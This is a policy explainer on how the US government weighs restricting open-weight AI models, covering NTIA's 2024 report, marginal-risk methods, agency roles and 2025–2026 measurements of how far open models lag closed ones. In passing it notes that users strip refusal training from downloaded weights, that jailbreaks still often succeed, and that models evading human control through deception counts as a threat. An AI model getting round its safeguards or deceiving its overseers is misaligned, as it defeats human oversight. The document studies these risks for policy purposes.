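# US Government Monitoring of Open AI Models and the Conditions for Restricting Them

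## Open-weight models and US policy since 2023

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a website or a programming interface. Since October 2023, the US government has been trying to decide whether it should ever stop developers from publishing weights. The government's fullest answer came in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, recommended not restricting open-weight models for now, monitoring them, and preparing to act if the evidence changed.

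### What a downloaded model allows

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a typed question. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Adapting a finished model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one, so someone who downloads the weights can build on the developer's work without paying for the original training.

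"Open-weight" means less openness than "open source" does among programmers, because a developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data and code private. Nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's several billion weights the way a programmer can find a flaw by reading source code. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) called the two kinds of openness "fundamentally different" in a 2025 statement on federal AI policy. Developers can also choose among many arrangements between closed and open, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, widening access in stages, or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce.

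NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a background chapter of the 2024 report, describes the advantages of holding a model's weights. The holder can train the model further on new text, such as text in a language the developer neglected, shrink it to fit a smaller machine, or merge it with other models. Running the model on one's own computers also avoids sending data elsewhere, which matters to a hospital with patient records or a bank with customer accounts. Some closed developers let customers do a little of this, but on the developer's machines and terms.

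The same freedom creates the policy problem, for three reasons. The first is that nobody can recall a release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. Legal pressure is somewhat more effective for very large models, since their users often need commercial data centres to run them.

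The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with it once they download it. The operator of a closed model can notice a customer who keeps asking about pathogens and close the account, but an open-weight developer has no account to close. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from this loss of control and asks where the law can still apply.

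Finally, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can remove this safeguard with further training and share the altered copy. Closed models are also vulnerable, as NTIA acknowledged, because users find prompts that get around their refusals. But unlike the publisher of an open model, the developer of a closed one can fix the weakness for every user at once.

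### From the 2023 order to NTIA's advice

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the government a name for the models that worried it: dual-use foundation models. To qualify, a model must have learned from broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order had three examples:

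- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or concealment

A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards against such uses. This clause is important for open-weight models because safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public.

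The size requirement became outdated. By mid-2024, NTIA could cite Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had about eight billion parameters, too few to qualify, but beat the qualifying Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools, which work with proteins or DNA, have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

Biden's order did not restrict publishing weights. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of potential dual-use models report their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's only measure on open weights was section 4.6, which gave the department, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult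 the public and report back with recommendations.

NTIA requested public comment on February 26, 2024, with a deadline of March 27. In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency acknowledged that "openness" and "wide availability" had no agreed definition. It received 332 comments, held two public events, and published its report on July 30.

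In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), officials weighed three courses.

The government could restrict model weights by banning some releases, controlling exports, licensing access or requiring staged release. This might keep dangerous tools from criminals and rival states. It would also hamper research, including on safety, and could push talent and investment abroad. Some commenters thought that publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment. NTIA also noted that the risks would persist despite US restrictions if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too.

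Monitoring open models and building the capacity to respond gives the government more time and allows narrower measures later, but it requires considerable public spending, burdens companies (especially smaller ones), and carries some risk of exposing trade secrets.

The government could accept open models without intervening, or promote them through subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers the least, but officials would understand the risks less well and have fewer ways to address them.

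NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models and kept restriction as a later option. It based this choice on marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence that might settle the question.

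The recommended programme has three steps. The government should first collect evidence by encouraging audits and disclosure (or compelling them where appropriate), doing and funding research, and keeping a list of specific risks with measurable indicators for each. It should then evaluate that evidence by comparing the indicators with thresholds set beforehand and tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones. Finally, it should act once the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. It might restrict models or intervene further downstream, for example by tightening control of the physical materials that a weapon requires.

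NTIA acknowledged in its report that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so much of its advice was about building that capacity. It also warned that, because most research examines models that have already been released, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a dangerous model might arrive only after its release. As a partial remedy, it proposed testing the best closed models to forecast what open ones would later do.

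In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) gave a more positive account than its findings did, describing the recommendations as supporting wide availability of "the key components of powerful AI models". FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* was closer to the text, calling the report "ultimately inconclusive" on whether the country needs restrictions.

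The NTIA report is advisory. It does not bind developers or require any agency to set a threshold or count anything. NTIA expressly declined to examine in detail whether the government had the legal power to restrict model weights.

### What later policy kept

Biden's order, which led to the NTIA report, lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. This removed the order as a basis for the reporting duties. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he told his advisers to write an action plan and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, a description broad enough to cover the NTIA report.

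That plan came out in July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes it to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. The plan firmly supports open models. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, open models free startups from dependence on a closed supplier, serve businesses that cannot send their data outside the company, and make rigorous academic research possible. The plan also argues that America should supply the leading open models because they could become the world's standard in some fields. It leaves the decision to publish a model "fundamentally up to the developer". Semafor's *Trump's AI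 plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, since some in the administration worried that China was profiting from shared American knowledge.

The plan also directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of AI models, to evaluate the most advanced, or "frontier", systems for national security risks. CAISI is to examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems used in the American economy.

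Some of this matches NTIA's advice. The plan and NTIA's report both favour hiring technical experts, keeping security tests up to date and widening researchers' access to computing power. Both also treat closed American models as an early warning. NTIA wanted to foresee what open models would do, while the plan predicts that American frontier risks will be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". The plan has no counterpart to NTIA's indicators and thresholds, and no provision for restricting weights if a risk grows. Its passages on open models and on testing do not cite the NTIA report. The similarities may owe as much to work CAISI was already doing as to NTIA's advice.

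In 2026 the White House moved towards testing models before release, though again not American open models. Trump signed an order in June that gives the government access to certain models within the 30 days before their release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models") describes the framework that the White House showed leading companies on August 4. Developers of closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities submit them voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt, though a leap in capability could bring them in later. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was relaying American press reports based on unnamed sources, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is right, the policy omits the criteria NTIA had recommended for deciding which models need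 testing before their weights become public, even though testing after release helps least with open models.

### The agencies involved

Responsibility for open models lies with several bodies, and the one that tests models has no power to restrict them.

| Body | Where it sits | Its part in this subject |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Commerce Department | Wrote the 2024 report; under the 2025 plan, encourages small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models |
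| CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Tests American and foreign models and develops standards |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Commerce Department | Runs export controls |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure resist cyberattacks |
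| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Gathers signals intelligence and protects national security systems; contributes to model testing |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | White House | Advises the president on science; its director co-wrote the 2025 plan |
| National Security Council (NSC) | White House | Coordinates security policy across departments |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | White House | Oversees spending and federal rules |

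LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It cannot issue regulations, although the law firm Steptoe suggested in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that its findings might prompt other agencies to do so. It also relies on developers' cooperation. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 newsletter article, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI models with few or no safeguards to test before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group that CAISI oversees, does the testing and draws on the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

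CISA is involved mostly after something has gone wrong. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, highlighted the 2025 plan's recommendation that the agency revise its incident response playbooks to account for AI.

BIS can impose restrictions and has mainly used that power on hardware. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that BIS acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS may therefore not be the agency that decides questions this political, even though it holds the legal power. The rule also formally rescinded a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing that Commerce had declined to enforce since early 2025, according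 to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

### Who publishes open models now

In 2024, NTIA named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as the leading publishers of open weights. All were American or European. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers. DeepSeek is among the best known, and CAISI has compared its V4 Pro model with other leading systems. CAISI can do this without an agreement with the company because anyone can download the weights. But a US ban on publishing weights would not stop developers in China from publishing theirs, and in 2026 Chinese models reopened the debate in Washington over restrictions.

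## The added risk of releasing weights

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the expected harm if the developer publishes them, minus the expected harm if the developer keeps them private and would-be attackers rely on closed models, older open models, search engines and other tools they have. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. NTIA's 2024 advice against restricting open-weight models depends on this comparison.

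Total risk is the expected harm from the new model, all older models and every other tool combined. It can be high while the marginal risk is close to zero, for example when a new model only provides information already available from ten others. Capability is what a model can do in a test. A capable model may add little risk if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, or if something other than a lack of help was holding them back. The added risk may be large even for a fairly crude model if it makes some kind of abuse cheap to carry out for the first time. Because the alternatives keep changing, a model's marginal risk can change from one year to the next.

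### Six steps for estimating it

A 2023 policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to compare open models with closed models or with earlier technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) then turned this advice into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how, and tried it on two kinds of misuse.

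| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: the misuse, the attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for weaknesses | Individuals or online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
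| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools in defenders' hands | Platforms remove images they know about |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Real incidents; anyone can use a model that someone else has tailored to a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk | Defenders can add language models to their own tools | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
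| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance with attackers holds | Models already released stay in circulation whatever future ones can do |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for intimate images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society.

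The method also explains why researchers could look at the same facts and disagree. A 2023 study by Gopal and others looked at capability, and found that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information is on the internet, and cited two studies in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

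Their low estimate for software flaws is from February 2024 and depends heavily on the assumptions in step 6. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, described growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. That evidence comes largely from AI companies and covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of open weights. It is still reason enough to redo the 2024 assessment before relying on it.

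Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but the paper openly acknowledges the limits of its method. The method covers only known dangers and gives no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or to account for the harms of not releasing a model, so it cannot settle by itself whether a developer should publish.

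### NTIA's stricter test, and benefits beside risks

Five months later NTIA adopted the idea, narrowed it and extended it to benefits. Under NTIA's definition, a risk or benefit of open weights is marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It differs in size between large models with published weights and the same kind of model without them.
- It is greater for these large models than for smaller AI models and for other technology, such as search engines.
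- It comes from future releases, over and above what the weights already in circulation allow.

The last condition is there because a restriction can affect only models that are still private.

Under these conditions, the added harm that NTIA could document best was fake sexual imagery, including images of children. It concluded that open models had increased this risk beyond that posed by closed models and older technology. But the models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people used to make such material, has 860 million parameters, far too few to count as a dual-use foundation model. NTIA acknowledged that restricting large models would not address this problem.

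NTIA also cautioned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another one. The marginal risk comparison is meant to stop the government from treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives.

### What a restriction would give up

A ban on publishing weights could still let developers offer their models through a website or programming interface. People would then lose only the uses that require the weights themselves.

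Some of the clearest benefits of open weights are in research. Scientists who study how a model produces its answers often need to see inside it. They also need the model to stay the same, but closed developers regularly retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 project that used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. NTIA added that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had helped researchers study how developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. Some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, also requires the training data.

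Defenders also benefit from running a model on their own computers, because they can use it on sensitive material without sending that material to an outside supplier. SecurityBERT, for example, is an adapted open model that detects cyber threats while protecting private data. NTIA cautioned, however, that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. The ability to find flaws also helps attackers, so it counts as both a benefit and a risk of releasing weights.

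Releasing weights plausibly helps competition, but the benefit is poorly measured. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the 3.3 million hours of processor time Meta used to train the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud rates. A start-up that downloads the models pays none of that. By 2026, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. Free weights can therefore help small firms build products, but NTIA doubted that they would increase competition much among the companies that train the most advanced models. Free weights might even strengthen a dominant firm by making its technology the standard.

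Kapoor and colleagues called the size of these economic benefits "largely undocumented". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed whether open releases help or harm competition as a key evidence gap. NTIA pointed to open-source software, which has added trillions of dollars to the world economy, but weights differ too much from source code for the comparison to be conclusive.

Openness may also reduce the danger of monoculture, in which so many products depend on one model that they all fail together. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that exposed a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors. But NTIA noted that an open model also creates a monoculture if enough people adopt it.

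### The argument for waiting

With risks and benefits side by side, NTIA's case for leaving open weights unrestricted in 2024 has three premises:

1. The government should judge a release by what it adds to existing risks and benefits.
2. The evidence could not show whether the added risks of open models exceeded their added benefits.
3. A ban would itself stop much of the evidence from being gathered.

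The government should watch and prepare, but not yet restrict open models, only if the models released in the meantime will do no serious and lasting harm.

### Which baseline counts

The premise that a release should count for what it adds sounds uncontroversial, but the amount depends on what one compares the release with.

Comparing a model with the internet tests whether the model helps an attacker at all. This is a sensible first step, but the result includes harm that closed models would also cause, so it cannot isolate the effect of publishing weights.

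Comparing an open model with closed models isolates the added risk of releasing weights, as long as the comparison includes the closed models' protections. An open and a closed model may give equally good advice on a dangerous task, but only the closed one has an operator who can step in. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are therefore safe, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that attempts to get around safeguards still succeeded at a high rate. An assessor therefore has to measure how much protection a closed model actually provides.

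Existing open models are the most relevant baseline for a decision about a single release, since an attacker can download them whatever the government decides. They also make a new release look more harmless than any other baseline does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Two Chinese open models had done about as well, so the release added little compared with them. The comparison with human experts is much less reassuring, because the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for experts.

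*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes deciding how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. Open models that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those on a par with them would get standardised tests, and those well below them would get lighter checks. This is simple to apply, but it measures relative capability, which is only part of marginal risk. Whenever closed models improve, an open model whose abilities haven't changed moves towards the lighter checks, even if its release would be the first to make a dangerous capability available without anyone's supervision.

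### Small increases that add up

Measuring added risk against existing open models has another weakness, because every release raises the baseline. Bengio and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each increase looks acceptable on its own.

In a hypothetical example, the risk of some kind of attack is set at 100 before the first release, and each of ten releases raises it by 5 per cent over the previous level. The first release takes it to 105 and the second to 110.25. After the tenth, it is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. The total risk has grown by about 63 per cent, although no assessor saw an increase of more than 5 per cent from any one release.

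Officials applying NTIA's third condition could easily make this error, because the condition covers only the risk that a future model adds to that of the weights already in circulation. The remedy in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is to decide first how much risk is tolerable and hold that level fixed. If the limit in the example were 125, the fifth release would raise the risk to about 128 and exceed it. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model added no larger a percentage than any of the four before it, but the total risk would still be over the limit. NTIA's recommended thresholds could serve as the fixed limit if officials define them as levels of risk and do not reset them after each release.

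The growth is not inevitable, because defences can improve too. The 2025 edition noted that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Suppose that after each release in the example, better defences cut the risk by 5 per cent. Each round then multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and after ten rounds it is about 98, slightly below where it began. Anyone who justifies further releases by citing better defences therefore needs to check that the defences are keeping up.

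### What missing evidence shows

NTIA wrote in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if it could perfectly predict how models would perform, and it did not claim that open models were safe. The report ends its survey with open questions, including whether open weights help safety research more than they help misuse, whether they help attackers more than defenders, and how to weigh such effects against abusive images.

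The two biology studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited are evidence of low added risk, at least for the models they tested. The six incomplete studies didn't examine the risk properly, so they provide very little evidence in either direction, and a reader who takes them as reassurance will be too confident.

In July 2024 NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. The following year, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models could give such help, and a weapon still requires materials, equipment and practical skill. But within about a year, NTIA's conclusion had become much harder to support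 for new models.

Opponents of restrictions reply that missing evidence is also a poor reason to restrict anything. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues wanted strong justification before the government put heavy burdens on open developers, and NTIA would restrict models only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Under NTIA's rule, a lack of evidence favours publication, even though the benefits are often as poorly measured as the risks. This is defensible when the worst plausible harm is moderate, but harder to defend when the risk is a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people.

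NTIA chose to gather better evidence while it waited, but progress has been slow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published more than two years after NTIA's report, found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with the alternatives.

### Whether irreversibility justifies acting sooner

NTIA was right that a ban would reduce the evidence available. Independent researchers need weights for most useful testing, and their results help developers fix later models. But this is a stronger argument against banning all open models than against restricting a few of the most capable, because researchers could still study the rest and the government could give vetted researchers access to the restricted ones. Publishing weights is also a poor way to learn about misuse, because developers cannot see what people do with their copies.

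The more serious objection is that the government cannot take a model back if it finds a serious danger after allowing its release. If it instead delays the release for three months and finds nothing wrong, the public loses three months of benefits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* concludes that this makes what a developer does before publication more important.

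There are three good replies to the argument that a release should be delayed because it is irreversible. First, every release is irreversible, including harmless ones, so irreversibility matters only when there is also some reason to expect serious harm. Second, a delay achieves less if another developer, perhaps abroad, soon publishes something equivalent. Third, restrictions can also do lasting harm, since researchers and investors who move to another country may not return.

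These replies are stronger arguments against a ban than against testing. Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers should not publish weights without assessing the risks, and that the usual tests for closed models are not enough. An assessor should also test the model with its protections removed, since an attacker could remove them. Developers can also reduce the danger by removing harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues reported that this can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added later, but that it may weaken useful abilities and that determined attackers can still retrain models on harmful examples.

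NTIA proposes testing closed models first. This partly answers the objection, because open models have tended to match the abilities of closed ones within about a year. But it works only if officials run the tests in time and decide beforehand which results would make them act. Otherwise, developers will release each open model before the government has decided whether to restrict it.

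## The time between closed and open models reaching a capability

NTIA's plan to monitor open models now and restrict them later, if necessary, works only if officials learn of a dangerous capability before someone releases an open model that has it. Officials have from when leading closed models gain a capability until open-weight models gain the same one, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

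Restrictions work best before an open model has a capability, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. Closed models show which capabilities open models may soon have. NTIA wanted the government to test the best closed models and to compare how fast open and closed models improve on complex tasks, which would show when an open model was about to catch up. NTIA called such measures leading indicators.

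All this assumes that closed models reach a capability first. If an open model reached one first, there would be no gap in which to prepare. The length of the gap also depends on the starting date. A developer may have a capable model internally for months before releasing it, but researchers usually have to count from the public release.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

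For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The day's lag was the time since that date. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and used a lenient standard, under which an open model matched a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

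The measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has matched a closed one. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 18 (153.5), so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the two can count as equal under a lenient rule, which shortens the measured lag.

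Epoch gave two reasons why its estimate might be too low. First, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. Second, closed developers do not always release their best models.

CAISI (2026) used some non-public benchmarks and found a longer lag, about eight months, for the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method came from the study of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

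p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated ability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one public set of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

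*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests can exaggerate the gap if researchers run an open model through an outside host that serves a degraded version. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's weights on cloud servers it controlled and reproducing one of the company's published scores.

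The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, measured the lag only for cyber ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The lag had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

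AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leader in cyber ability even when new. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range.

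AISI put less weight on the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. A model can also stall in a simulated attack because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so its tests probably understate their abilities slightly.

Other estimates vary. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cited outside data that put the general lag at four to eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, released on June 16, with a closed model from December 2025 on overall ability and with one from February 2026 on cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a separate index of cyber ability.

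| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
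| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not establish a trend. AISI found a shorter lag in cyber capabilities in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities grew by a month. AISI and Epoch also used different tests.

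### Why one dangerous skill can have a different lag

A general index is an average, so it can hide a skill where an open model is unusually strong. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models overall but only four months behind in cyber. An official who planned around the general figure would have expected two more months of warning than they got. Officials cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the cyber lag can also be longer than the general one. Epoch's estimate of the cyber lag for GLM-5.3 is longer than its general average from earlier in the year.

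"Cyber" combines several skills, and open models may lag by a different amount on each. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's newest model just before the company was due to publish its weights. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code and asked it to build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The most capable models achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 achieved it for none. Nobody could yet say how long the lag would be for this skill, because open models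 had not caught up.

All these estimates measure past lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed model scored 60, and open models may take more or less than 3.4 months to match it. AISI similarly warned that its measured lag could not predict whether open models would match the unusually large gains in cyber ability made by two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

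None of the estimates in the table measures how much a model helps with biological weapons, another danger that led to NTIA's report. AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

### How much warning the government gets

NTIA's study took nine months, longer than every lag in the table. If a closed model had gained a dangerous capability on October 30, 2023, the day President Biden ordered the study, an open model four months behind would have matched it at the end of February 2024, within days of NTIA's request for public comments. An open model eight months behind would have matched it at the end of June, a month before the report.

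The comparison is somewhat unfair, because NTIA was consulting the public on a broad question rather than responding to a particular danger. But after those nine months the government had only a recommendation, and any restriction would have taken more time.

The warning that officials can use is shorter than the lag:

usable warning = lag − time to test − time to decide − time for the measure to take effect.

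If testing a closed model takes one month, deciding on a restriction takes three, and the restriction needs another month to take effect, the whole process takes five months. A six-month lag between closed and open models would leave one month to spare, but with a four-month lag the restriction would come a month too late. Trump's June 2026 order makes it possible to test some closed models 30 days before release. With a four-month lag, testing that early would let the restriction take effect just as the open model caught up. Officials should plan for a lag shorter than the average, since open models will reach some capabilities sooner.

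### Mythos Preview and Zhipu's open model

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. In September, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits on its own at a comparable level. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published this account in November, after a joint investigation. Their chairmen wrote that the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cyber.

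The dates suggest that the model was GLM-5.3. Zhipu announced it on August 14 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports that Zhipu used the delay for safety tests with vetted security partners and then released the weights under a permissive licence. If GLM-5.3 was the model, its weights became public between four and five months after Mythos Preview appeared. The September report came after the release, too late for officials to stop it.

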